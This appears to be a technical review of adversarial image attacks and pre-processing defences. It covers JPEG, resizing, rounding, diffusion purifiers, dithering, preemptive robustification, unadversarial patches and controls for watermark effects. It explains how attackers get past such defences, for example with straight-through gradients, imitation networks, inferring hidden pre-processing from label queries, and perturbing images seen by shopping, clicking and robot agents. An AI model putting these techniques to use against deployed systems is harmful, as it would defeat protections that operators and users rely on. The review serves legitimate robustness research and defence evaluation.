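When a classifier's system crops, resizes or compresses every image it receives, the operation comes after the attack and can remove part of the perturbation. An attacker who doesn't know about the operation may need a perturbation several times as large, but one who does can often avoid most of that increase. Defences based on pre-processing therefore tend to look much stronger in their first tests than in later ones.

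### Changes that the system ignores

Write g for the pre-processing and f for the classifier, so the system's answer to an image x is f(g(x)). If g(x + δ) equals g(x), the perturbation δ has no effect, however large it is. Common operations ignore many changes in this way:

- A centre crop from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 discards a border 16 pixels wide, which is 23% of the image.
- Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and discards the rest. From 1024 by 1024 to 224 by 224, it keeps about 1 pixel in 21.
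- Rounding to 256 brightness levels erases any change smaller than half a level, if the pixel started on a whole level.
- JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each. It erases changes too small to alter any rounded amount.

The same operations can remove a watermark. If a logo lies entirely within the outer 16 pixels, the centre crop discards it, so it can't affect the classifier.

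Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know about these operations. Their attacks see only the system's labels, not its gradients. One of them, HopSkipJump, estimates the gradient by making many small random changes to the image and recording which ones change the label. The table gives the average L2 perturbation it needed to change a ResNet-18 classifier's label, with up to 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

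| Pre-processing | Attacker doesn't know | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The 16.5 can be explained by the share of pixels that reaches the classifier. The random changes are spread evenly over the whole image, but the classifier receives only (224/1024)² of the pixels, and so only 224/1024 of the perturbation's L2 norm. An attack on the classifier alone needs a norm of 3.6, so the attacker needs 3.6 × 1024/224 = 16.5 over the whole image. The same calculation for the crop gives 4.1, close to the measured 4.2.

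An attacker who knows about the crop can attack the cropped picture and then restore the original border, which brings the figure back down to 3.6. For resizing, the attacker shrinks the picture, attacks the small version, and calculates the smallest change to the large picture that would make it shrink to that attacked version. Extra queries don't make up for not knowing about the pre-processing. In a test with another attack, the uninformed attacker's perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than the informed attacker's.

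Bilinear resizing still hinders an informed attacker somewhat, because each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. With equal weights, the attacker can move the average by 0.1 by moving all four pixels by 0.1. That perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.2 but an L∞ norm of only 0.1, so the apparent protection depends partly on which norm is used to measure the perturbation.

These figures don't predict what FGSM or PGD would need. If an attacker computes the gradient through the crop, the gradient is exactly zero for every discarded pixel, so the attack doesn't change those pixels. A gradient-based attack wastes perturbation on them only if the attacker leaves the crop out of the gradient calculation.

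Rounding and JPEG helped the informed attacker, who needed less than the 3.6 required with no pre-processing. One reason is that rounding can enlarge a change as well as erase it. Suppose the picture in the earlier four-pixel example had scored 1.1 instead of 1.2, and the system rounded each pixel to the nearest tenth. A step just over 0.15 would then count as 0.2 and lower the score by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, enough to change the label. Without rounding, the attacker would need a step of 1.1/6 = 0.183. At the actual score of 1.2, however, rounding raises the necessary step from 0.20 to 0.25. JPEG may also have reduced the pictures' margins, as it probably did when Evans and colleagues compressed pictures before attacking them.

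Keeping the pre-processing secret offers little protection if the attacker can query the system. Sitawarin and colleagues worked out the operation from the labels alone. They found two pictures that differed by one brightness level in a single pixel but received different labels. Then they guessed an operation and altered both pictures in ways that it would erase. Neither label can change if the guess is right, but at least one probably will if it is wrong, because both pictures are so close to the decision boundary.

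On models hosted publicly by Hugging Face, it took about 49 queries on average to identify a common type of resizing, 52 for a crop, and 70 for the JPEG quality. When the system could resize to anything from 200 to 800 pixels, identifying the resizing took 632 queries, still far fewer than the 5,000 the attack used for each picture.

### Compression after the attack

JPEG compression was one of the first operations researchers tried as a defence. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked ImageNet validation images with FGSM, without accounting for compression, and then compressed them at quality 75. The OverFeat network they used classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

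| Perturbation budget (brightness levels) | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG restored most of the accuracy lost to the smallest perturbation but much less of that lost to larger ones. Rounding would produce this pattern, since a larger change is more likely to alter the rounded amounts. But Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed small perturbations.

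JPEG's effect depends on where it changes the picture and in which direction, not just on the size of the changes. To test this, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked picture in place of the real compression. At a budget of 1 level, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, while real compression raised it to 48%.

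Much later, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found some support for the rounding explanation in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They predicted what share of JPEG's pattern amounts would round back to their clean values after an attack. Pictures with a higher share were more likely to survive, but the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.26 on the two tasks tested, so rounding explains only part of the effect.

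Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG compression was far from a solution, even though they used a one-step attack that ignored the compression, which is about the easiest test of a defence.

### Attacking through the pre-processing

An attacker who knows about the pre-processing g targets the whole system f(g(x)), not just the classifier f. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-processed image g(x), then uses the chain rule to propagate it back through g to the original image x. This is exact and easy for cropping and resizing, because each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels.

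Rounding makes the attack harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The exact gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change could still alter the label, so this is another case of hidden gradients, or gradient masking.

An attacker can get around this by approximating the gradient. The simplest way is to apply the real rounding when computing the classifier's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. In the four-pixel example, this "straight-through" method recovers the weights (2, −1, 1, −2) exactly. For a more complicated operation, the attacker can compute the gradient through a smooth version of it or through a second network trained to imitate it. If the operation is random, averaging the gradient over several runs helps.

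Räber and colleagues tried several of these methods on systems that compress every image. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 8 brightness levels and, unless they state otherwise, 10 steps of PGD. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural networks that compress images. CRDR has a setting for realism (how closely its output resembles natural photographs), and the table shows results for the high setting.

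| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 60.8% | 27.2% | 57.4% |
| PGD through the compressor (smooth version for JPEG) | 5.2% | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| PGD with the straight-through method | 10.0% | 3.2% | 50.8% |
| PGD through an imitation of the compressor | 0.2% | 0.02% | 26.6% |

PGD with the Hyperprior compressor's own gradients had no effect, and replacing those gradients with random numbers gave almost the same results. Someone who ran only that attack might have thought the defence nearly perfect. But an attacker who didn't know about the compressor cut accuracy to 27%, and one who imitated it cut accuracy almost to zero. Full access to a system therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack, and a fair evaluation has to try several attacks.

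CRDR did better, and Räber and colleagues argue that realistic compression is harder to attack because it replaces fine detail with plausible new detail, such as invented leaf texture, while keeping the image close to the natural photographs the classifier was trained on. They checked that the loss was no more jagged at high realism than at low, which suggests the extra robustness is real and doesn't come from hiding gradients.

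Longer attacks removed much of the protection, but high realism still protected better than low realism. In a test on 5,000 pictures with a budget of 8 levels, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 reduced accuracy at high realism from 24.4% to 6.5%. With a budget of 4 levels, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. High realism also preserves more clean accuracy (62.0% against 46.1%), but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because the classifier kept about 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism and only about 17% at low realism.

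Realism seems to help, but clean accuracy was 17 points lower with CRDR than with Hyperprior. Putting CRDR in front of 11 networks that were already robust lowered accuracy for all of them.

### Purifiers that redraw the image

Diffusion purifiers go further in replacing detail. They add random noise to an image, then remove it with a network trained on natural photographs, in the hope that the perturbation disappears too. Lin and colleagues tested them on an AI agent that had to choose a named product from five photographs on a web-shop page. The attacker perturbed the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation budget was 64 brightness levels, which is easily visible, although people could still recognise the products.

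The attacker knew the agent's model in every test, but knew about the defence only in the tests in the last column. In those tests, the attack ran 60 steps through the defence, using the straight-through method or a similar one where the defence had no usable gradient.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, defence unknown | Accuracy, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
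| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that JPEG and random noise protect mostly because the attacker doesn't know about them. Diffusion purifiers kept far more of their protection against informed attackers, and 80.8% for a loss of 5.3 points is the strongest result for any defence discussed here. The team describes the purifiers' results against informed attackers as upper bounds, because these systems are difficult to attack well and a better attack could lower the figures. The test covered only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the weaker purifier runs from 45% to 70%.

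The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. Many diffusion purifiers were built for images of 256 by 256 pixels, so existing systems shrink the input first. Shrinking can make small print unreadable even when it would do little harm to a picture of a dog. When the agent had to answer questions about text in photographs, shrinking and purifying lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points, although that system also combined the answers from more runs.

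Knowing the type of defence can also help an attacker who doesn't know its exact setting. On the text questions, with a budget of 8 levels, the team optimised perturbations to survive JPEG at a random quality between 60 and 95. The agent kept 70.6% accuracy when the system compressed at quality 20, outside that range. Adding a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5%.

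### Defences without a full adaptive test

Some recent results make pre-processing look effective mainly because the attack didn't account for it. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that choose where to click on a screenshot. Their attack, a form of PGD with a budget of 16 levels, made the models click outside the correct area 75% and 73% of the time. When the system applied JPEG compression or blur that the attack hadn't accounted for, these rates fell to between 13% and 21%. The success rates of attacks aimed at a particular wrong button fell from 45% and 63% to below 5%.

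The same operations lowered accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 points, so they probably caused some of the remaining wrong clicks. Ran and Zhao conclude that fixed pre-processing considerably suppresses their attack but also harms normal use, and they leave adaptive defences to future work.

An attack that allowed for the compression would probably recover part of the loss. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of a web-shopping agent, PRAC, in which JPEG cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising the perturbation through JPEG brought the rate back up to 53.3%, so JPEG still helped, but by much less than the first test suggested.

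The evidence for dithering is more complicated because a recent study included an informed attack. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, much as newspaper printing imitates grey with black dots. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) dithered images to three levels per colour, then blurred them before passing them to DINOv2. The strongest attack in the study, SIA, doesn't take the dithering into account but uses random resizing, flips and noise to find perturbations that survive pre-processing in general.

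Without a defence, SIA with a budget of 3 levels cut accuracy from 94.9% to 0.4%. With dithering and blur, clean accuracy fell about 4 points to 90.8%, and accuracy under attack was 79.6%. The informed version of SIA lowered accuracy under attack only to 77.3%. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective against an attacker who knows about it.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The informed attack rounds the image during its search and uses the straight-through method to get past the rounding, but as described, it never includes the blur. An attacker could compute the blur's gradient exactly, because blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. Blur also provides much of the protection. On its own, it kept accuracy at 69.7% under SIA and had the same clean accuracy as the full defence.

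The results without blur suggest the same thing. With dithering alone, the informed attack lowered accuracy by a further 5.9 points with three levels and 9.6 with four, compared with about 2 points when blur followed. Belousov and colleagues take the smaller drop with blur to mean that blur acts as a second line of defence, but the attack could equally have done less damage because it had not allowed for the blur.

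The informed attack also seems to have had trouble with its gradients. When it rounded the image at every step, it almost stopped working, and accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6% even with no defence. Belousov and colleagues say constant rounding over-constrains the gradients. A likely reason is that even with 15 levels, the finest setting they tried, neighbouring levels are about 18 brightness values apart. A perturbation of at most 3 leaves most rounded pixels unchanged, so the attack keeps receiving nearly the same gradient. The team reported the worst result across all its settings, including rounding only half the time, but the attack did not target the complete defence in any of them.

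Dithering might still work under a stronger test. It did better than blur alone under the same attacks, and larger versions of DINOv2 handled it better. In an image-search test where the attacker didn't know about the dithering, the largest version scored 88.9 both on clean images without a defence and under SIA with three-level dithering and no blur.

### When pre-processing is not meant as a defence

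Face-recognition systems need to pre-process photographs to work. A detector finds the face, then the system crops and resizes it before a second network compares it with known faces. Since these steps are part of the normal system, they cause no extra loss of accuracy on clean images. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the recognition network but not of the detector.

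Researchers perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 people so that a face recognition system would fail to match them. When the attack and the system used the same detector to crop the faces, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, but the drop depended on the pair. Perturbations computed for MTCNN's crops worked 98–99% of the time when the system used RetinaFace, whose crops are similar, and 66–84% of the time when it used OpenCV.

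The method of resizing made little difference in the face-recognition study, while Sitawarin and colleagues found a large effect in their label-only study. The results may differ because the label-only attackers didn't know that the system resized the image at all. In the face-recognition study, the attack already included resizing, and only the formula for combining pixels differed. Leaving the operation out apparently weakens an attack much more than getting its details slightly wrong.

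Croft and colleagues restored much of the attacks' success by averaging the loss over nine pre-processing variations, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. For LowKey, one of their three attacks, success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. The variations came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the attacker had a good list of candidates without knowing exactly which pre-processing the system used. The team concludes that research on these attacks needs to account for pre-processing, and that varying it during the attack is an effective remedy.

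Even with a matching detector, the perturbation itself moved the crop. The face region that MTCNN found after the attack overlapped the original region by 93–94% on average, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. That small shift noticeably weakened LowKey, raising the similarity score between the attacked and original photographs, which the attack tries to lower, from −0.58 to −0.30.

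A watermark across a face could plausibly move the crop too. If the watermark is there before the attack, the attacker can compute the perturbation δ for the new crop. But a perturbation computed for the unmarked photograph might become less effective, even where the watermark doesn't cover it.

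## Can an image be altered in advance to make it harder to attack?

Yes, someone with a suitable network can alter an image slightly before any attack so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change its label, at least if the classifier has undergone adversarial training. Several teams have tested this by altering images and then attacking them, the same order as attacking a watermarked image. Unlike ordinary logos, these alterations were designed to make the image harder to attack, usually using a network's gradients and a label for the image.

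### Moving a picture to a safer point

Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who intercepts images on their way to a website. Before uploading an image x, the user can add a small alteration r and discard the original, which Moon and colleagues call preemptive robustification. It succeeds if the classifier labels x + r correctly and gives the same label to every image within ε of it, where ε is the largest change the attacker can make.

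Finding r is a two-level problem:

minimise over r [ maximise over δ J(x + r + δ, y) ], with ‖r‖ ≤ ρ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner level is an ordinary attack on the altered picture. The outer level looks for the alteration, within the defender's budget ρ, that leaves the attack the least to gain. The method solves the two together:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within ρ of it.
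2. Run 20 steps of PGD from the current picture.
3. Calculate how the loss at the attacked picture depends on the current picture, and move the current picture so as to lower it.
4. Pull the result back within ρ of the original, and repeat the process 100 times.

In the earlier four-pixel example, a defender who may change each pixel by up to 0.05 can raise the score from 1.2 to 1.5, which increases the minimum L∞ perturbation from 0.20 to 0.25. For any classifier, the minimum perturbation can't grow by more than the size of the alteration. If the nearest misclassified image is 0.20 from the original, it is at most 0.25 from an altered image that is 0.05 from the original.

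Moon and colleagues let the defender and the attacker change each image by up to the same amount. If the classifier were linear and pixel values had no limits, this would protect every correctly classified image. Their results for adversarially trained networks come fairly close to that. The table shows accuracy, with AutoAttack used for the attacks.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | Original attacked | Altered picture, grey-box attack | Altered picture, white-box attack |
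|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 86.7% | 51.7% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 90.9% | 71.2% | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 56.2% | 27.5% | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, L2, 3.0 | 55.0% | 27.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% |

In the L∞ tests, the grey-box attack success rate fell from 40% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and from 51% to 16% on ImageNet.

Both attackers have full access to the classifier. The grey-box attacker doesn't know anyone has altered the picture and attacks it as is. The white-box attacker knows the alteration method, tries to reverse it to recover the original, and attacks the recovered picture.

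The white-box attacker does worse than the grey-box attacker in the L∞ tests because of how Moon and colleagues count successes. A white-box attack succeeds only if the result lies within ε of the original image, which the attacker has never seen, and under the L∞ norm a single pixel that differs by more than ε breaks that limit. The grey-box attacker only has to stay within ε of the altered image. The grey-box column is therefore the relevant one for judging whether an altered image is harder to attack.

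Some of the protection could be an illusion caused by vanishing gradients, since the method flattens the loss that PGD follows. The ImageNet L∞ test shows signs of this. Accuracy under PGD alone was 8.7 points higher than under AutoAttack on altered images, but only 4.5 points higher on originals. AutoAttack combines four attacks, so vanishing gradients are less likely to make it fail.

Moon and colleagues also tested a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each picture, which allows a guarantee that holds for any attack within a set budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5, altering CIFAR-10 pictures in advance raised the share with a guaranteed correct label from 55.6% to 78.0%, so at least part of the gain isn't just a result of testing with weak attacks.

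### The defender needs a label and a model

People rarely label the pictures they upload, so Moon and colleagues used the classifier's own prediction as y. If that prediction is wrong, the method makes the wrong label harder to change, which would have applied to the roughly 44% of ImageNet pictures that the classifier mislabelled. In the L∞ tests, accuracy without an attack was exactly the same before and after the alteration.

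*The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) trains a second network to alter the pictures, so the defender needs labels during training but not for each new picture. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 for both attacker and defender, the certified error (the share of pictures for which a successful attack could not be ruled out) fell from 10.0% to 2.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for both, it fell only from 67.1% to 61.9%. The method also needed a classifier that was already fairly robust. With an ordinary MNIST classifier, the certified error stayed at 100%.

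Frosio and Kautz did not know whether the protection would carry over to other classifiers. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a faster method in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*. The method alters the picture to lower the loss, then computes an attack and shifts the picture in the opposite direction from the attack. They computed the alterations on one small, adversarially trained network and attacked the altered CIFAR-10 pictures on ten others. The alterations and attacks each had a budget of 8/255, and the attacks started from the altered picture.

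| Alteration | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| Lowers the loss on the unattacked picture only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 94.2% | 78.3% |

Protection transferred between these networks. Merely making the classifier more confident in the picture helped very little, which supports including an attack in the calculation.

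The newer method's lead over the older one is smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues took their labels from a separate classifier chosen for its accuracy, which probably explains why the altered pictures were easier to classify even without an attack. Of the pictures classified correctly before the attack, about 83% were still classified correctly after it with the newer method, and 81% with the older one.

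The alteration also raised the perturbation needed for an attack by less than the alteration's own size. On the largest target network, altered pictures attacked with PGD at 8 brightness levels did about as well (88.1%) as originals attacked at 4 levels (87.9%). By this rough comparison, an alteration of 8 levels raised the necessary perturbation by about 4 levels.

On ordinary networks, the protection almost disappeared. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose from 0% to 0.4% on one network and from 2.5% to 4.0% on another. Computing the alteration on the target network barely helped. However, attacks this strong could have hidden a real increase in the minimum perturbation.

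Wang and colleagues also devised an attack on such defences. An attacker who has the defender's network applies the defence a second time and subtracts the resulting change from the protected picture. On the same large network, this lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 86.3% to 76.2% for their own method, and from 80.5% to 73.6% for a shortened version of Moon and colleagues' method. Accuracy without protection was 74.0%, so the attack removed most of the benefit of the first method and all of the benefit of the second. It worked only with the exact network the defender had used.

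Subtracting the movement changes the protected picture by up to 8 levels, and AutoAttack can then apparently change the result by up to 8 more. Plain PGD does more damage when it is allowed to change the protected picture by 16 levels, lowering accuracy to 60.3%. The reversal therefore does not show that the protected picture was easy to attack in the first place.

### Sharpening, without a model or a label

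Images altered by these methods often have stronger contrast and sharper edges. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) therefore tests ordinary sharpening, which exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its eight neighbours. Sharpening requires no neural network, label or search.

Sharpening pictures before an attack lowered the attack's average success rate by 12.7 points. The perturbations were computed on one network and applied to 17 others, with budgets from 4 to 16 brightness levels. For attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong class, success fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Without an attack, accuracy changed by 0.2 points with mild sharpening and 1.5 with stronger sharpening. The benefit remained when the sharpened pictures were JPEG-compressed before the attack.

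Liang and Pun explain this by comparing the detail that sharpening adds with the average perturbation from ten networks. The cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Attacks therefore tend to soften edges slightly, while sharpening does the opposite. The overlap is far larger than expected by chance, but it accounts for only about 4% of the perturbation's squared length, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

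Of these methods, sharpening is the closest to ordinary photo editing. But Liang and Pun did not test an attacker who can compute gradients on the target network. The perturbations may have just transferred less well to the target. If so, the smallest perturbation that fools the target may not have changed.

### Visible patches and patterns

*Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known visible version, a patch designed to make images easier to classify rather than to defend against attackers. The team used gradient descent to design one patch for each class, pasting it on training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles and adjusting it to lower the loss. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3 points. When the team added noise, fog or other corruptions after the patch, the average gain was 31.7 points. A printed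 patch on a toy racing car raised the share of correctly classified photographs from 22% to 83% over 18 camera positions.

Salman and colleagues did not run an adversarial attack on the patched pictures. Their results make a larger margin plausible, but the patch may also have steepened the gradient.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, tested a defence against adversarial stickers and laser light. They put a patterned border around each object, with a different pattern for each class, and report large gains over unadversarial patches. However, they define the defence as adding the border to a picture that already carries the attack, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker starts from the bordered picture.

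Their comparison shows how closely an unadversarial patch can depend on one network. The network VGG-16 classified 98.2% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the patch was designed for it alone, and 70.4% when the patch was designed for several networks at once.

Visual prompting adds a learned pattern to every image a classifier receives. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) tested it as a defence for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

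| Pattern | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0% |
| One for all pictures, designed without attacks | 94.5% | 0% |
| One for all pictures, designed against attacks | 27.8% | 16.9% |
| One per class, designed together against attacks | 57.6% | 34.8% |

In the last version, the system tries all ten patterns on a picture and chooses the class that gets the highest confidence with its own pattern. The main difficulty was that a pattern designed for one class also makes the network more likely to assign pictures of other classes to that class. Chen and colleagues compare this to a backdoor trigger, a mark that makes a network give a preset answer. Patterns designed separately reached only 19.7% accuracy without an attack, and most of the improvement over them came from penalising this effect during design.

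Of the pictures the network classified correctly with the last pattern, about 60% were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with none for the unaltered network. Visible patterns may therefore protect ordinary networks where invisible alterations fail, partly because a larger alteration can raise the minimum perturbation further. But the pattern also greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and the pictures it still classified correctly may have been the easiest ones. The test attacks also may not have taken the pattern into account. Chen and colleagues computed attacks through the pattern when designing it, but they say only that the test attacks targeted "the victim model", which could mean the network without the pattern.

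*Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that patterns learned with an already robust network can inherit some of its robustness, although accuracy without an attack tends to fall.

The clearest test against an attacker who starts from a visibly altered object used traffic signs. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) changed the symbols and colours of seven signs, then attacked pictures of the new signs with full access to the network. Together with adversarial training, the new designs raised robust accuracy by up to 25.18% compared with earlier methods. They had to retrain the network while choosing the colours, because otherwise it would have stayed most robust on the original ones. In *RED*, Yang (2024) redesigned the backgrounds of road signs and reported better resistance to adversarial patches, both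 on screen and in print.

Frosio and Kautz separated the effect of redesigning characters from that of retraining the classifier, using 62 printed letters and digits and a budget of 0.1. Changing the shapes while leaving a robust classifier unchanged lowered the certified error from 13.9% to 11.8%. Retraining the classifier as well lowered it to 4.2%, so most of the improvement came with retraining. The guarantee covers any attack within the budget on the image of the altered character, which makes it good evidence that a visible change can make an image harder to attack.

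### Why an ordinary watermark may not help

A protective alteration works by changing many pixels in directions that favour the correct class. As in the earlier linear example, changes that don't line up with the network's weights mostly cancel out, and designers don't choose logos to match those weights.

Salman and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that the pattern's design matters. They trained a network on pictures carrying a fixed pattern of random noise for each class. Even with that training, it did worse under every type of corruption than an existing network did with optimised patches.

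Protective patches also differ by class, whereas a photographer usually puts the same mark on every picture, and a single mark can't favour the correct class in all of them. ImageNet's carton watermark is a partial exception because it may act much like an unadversarial patch on a picture of a carton.

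## Which control conditions separate the effect of the overlay from that of the attack?

When a classifier mislabels a picture that has both a watermark and an adversarial perturbation, the watermark alone may have caused the error. To find out, an experimenter needs to test the same picture with only the watermark and with only the perturbation. Further controls can show which property of the watermark matters, and whether the perturbation works because of its calculated pattern or just its size.

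This confound can be large. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) laid a cloth with an adversarial pattern in a robot arm's simulated workspace to make the networks controlling the arm fail at their tasks. On one group of long tasks, a network called π0 succeeded 79% of the time without the cloth and 2% with it. But a plain cloth had already lowered success to 43%, so the cloth accounted for 36 of the 77 percentage points lost and the pattern for only 41. In the other seven combinations of network and task group, the plain cloth changed success by at most 8 percentage points, so testing only those might have made the control seem unnecessary.

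### The four cells

Nobody can test the pattern without the cloth, but an attacker can perturb a picture that has no watermark. The complete design therefore has four cells: neither, watermark only, attack only, and both. In the last cell, the attack starts from the marked picture. Here are some invented error rates for the same 1,000 pictures:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 10% | 40% |
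| Watermark | 25% | 55% |

The interaction is the amount by which the watermark changes the attack's effect:

interaction = (both − watermark only) − (attack only − neither) = (55 − 25) − (40 − 10) = 0

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives an equivalent formula for patients who receive two treatments, one of them, or neither.

The attack raises the classifier's error rate by 30 points whether or not the picture has a watermark. The watermark raises it from 10% to 25% on unattacked pictures and from 40% to 55% on attacked ones, so errors are most common on pictures with both alterations. Someone who looked only at the attacked pictures might conclude that the watermark had helped the attacker, because they wouldn't see that it adds the same 15 points without the attack.

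### Different scales, different answers

The same table shows that the watermark did help the attacker as measured by attack success rate, which counts only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. If the pictures it got wrong stay wrong, the attack succeeds on 30 of every 90 unmarked pictures (33%) and on 30 of every 75 marked ones (40%).

The result changes again when errors are measured in odds. Without an attack, the watermark triples the odds of an error, from 1:9 to 1:3, but with an attack it multiplies them by only 1.8. The interaction is therefore zero in percentage points, positive in success rates and negative in odds. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they always interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. A report of "no interaction" therefore means little unless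 it specifies the scale.

The classifier's scores and probabilities can disagree in the same way. Suppose there are two classes and the margin starts at 5. The watermark takes off 2 and the attack takes off 3, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in the margin. Softmax turns the four margins into these probabilities for the correct class:

| | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
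| Neither | 5 | 99% |
| Watermark only | 3 | 95% |
| Attack only | 2 | 88% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

The attack lowers the probability by 11 points on the unmarked picture and by 45 on the marked one. Softmax is nearly flat at high margins and steep near zero, so the second alteration appears to do more damage than the first. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, describes the same problem with yes-or-no answers, where a change of scale can remove an interaction.

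Labels can exaggerate the effect further. In the earlier four-pixel example, a half-opaque logo on pixel 2 lowered the score from 1.2 to 0.9. An attack with a budget of 0.17 lowers either score by 1.02, to 0.18 without the logo and −0.12 with it. Only the picture with both the logo and the attack gets the wrong label, even though their effects on the score just add up.

The logo did make that picture easier to attack, so the change of label is not an artefact. But it did this by reducing the margin before the attack began, without making each step of the attack more damaging. An interaction in the margin would mean that the watermark had also changed how quickly the margin shrinks during the attack.

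The robot study is a real example of a four-cell design. Liu and colleagues showed the adversarial cloth to neither of the robot's two cameras, to one, to the other, or to both. With a second network, π0.5, success was 98%, 88%, 75% and 34%, respectively. The pattern lowered success by 10 and 23 points in the single views and by 64 in both, which is 31 more than the sum, and the team calls this strong synergy. But there is almost no synergy on a log-odds scale, where adding the two effects predicts about 31% success with both, close to the 34% they observed.

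Neither answer is very reliable, because 98% means only two failures in 100 attempts. With one failure, the log-odds prediction would be 18%, and with three it would be 40%. An experimenter who can see a classifier's scores can record the margins directly instead of inferring them from a few errors.

Some interactions hold on every scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. No rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove that reversal. The watermark on ImageNet's cartons makes unattacked cartons easier for ResNet-50 to recognise, so if it made attacked cartons harder to recognise, the interaction would hold on every scale. In less clear cases, it is best to publish all four cells along with the margins.

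### Control overlays

The four cells can show that a watermark matters, but not why. To find out why, the experimenter has to replace the watermark with overlays that share only some of its properties and repeat the attack with each one.

The simplest control is a blank patch with the same area, opacity and average colour as the watermark. If the patch lowers the minimum perturbation as much as the watermark does, hidden content or lost contrast is enough to explain the effect without the lettering. Letters fill only part of the box around them, so if they fill a fifth of it, a patch the size of the box covers five times as many pixels as they do. It would make sense to test one patch the size of the box and another with the same total area as the letters.

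In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) used blank sticky notes as a control for notes with words written on them. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a note with an unrelated word, then made a second version of each by covering the word in the note's colour. With the blank note, the 22 models in their main table were right 97% to 99.6% of the time. The word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 models that match pictures with text. Both versions included the note, so it can't explain the drop.

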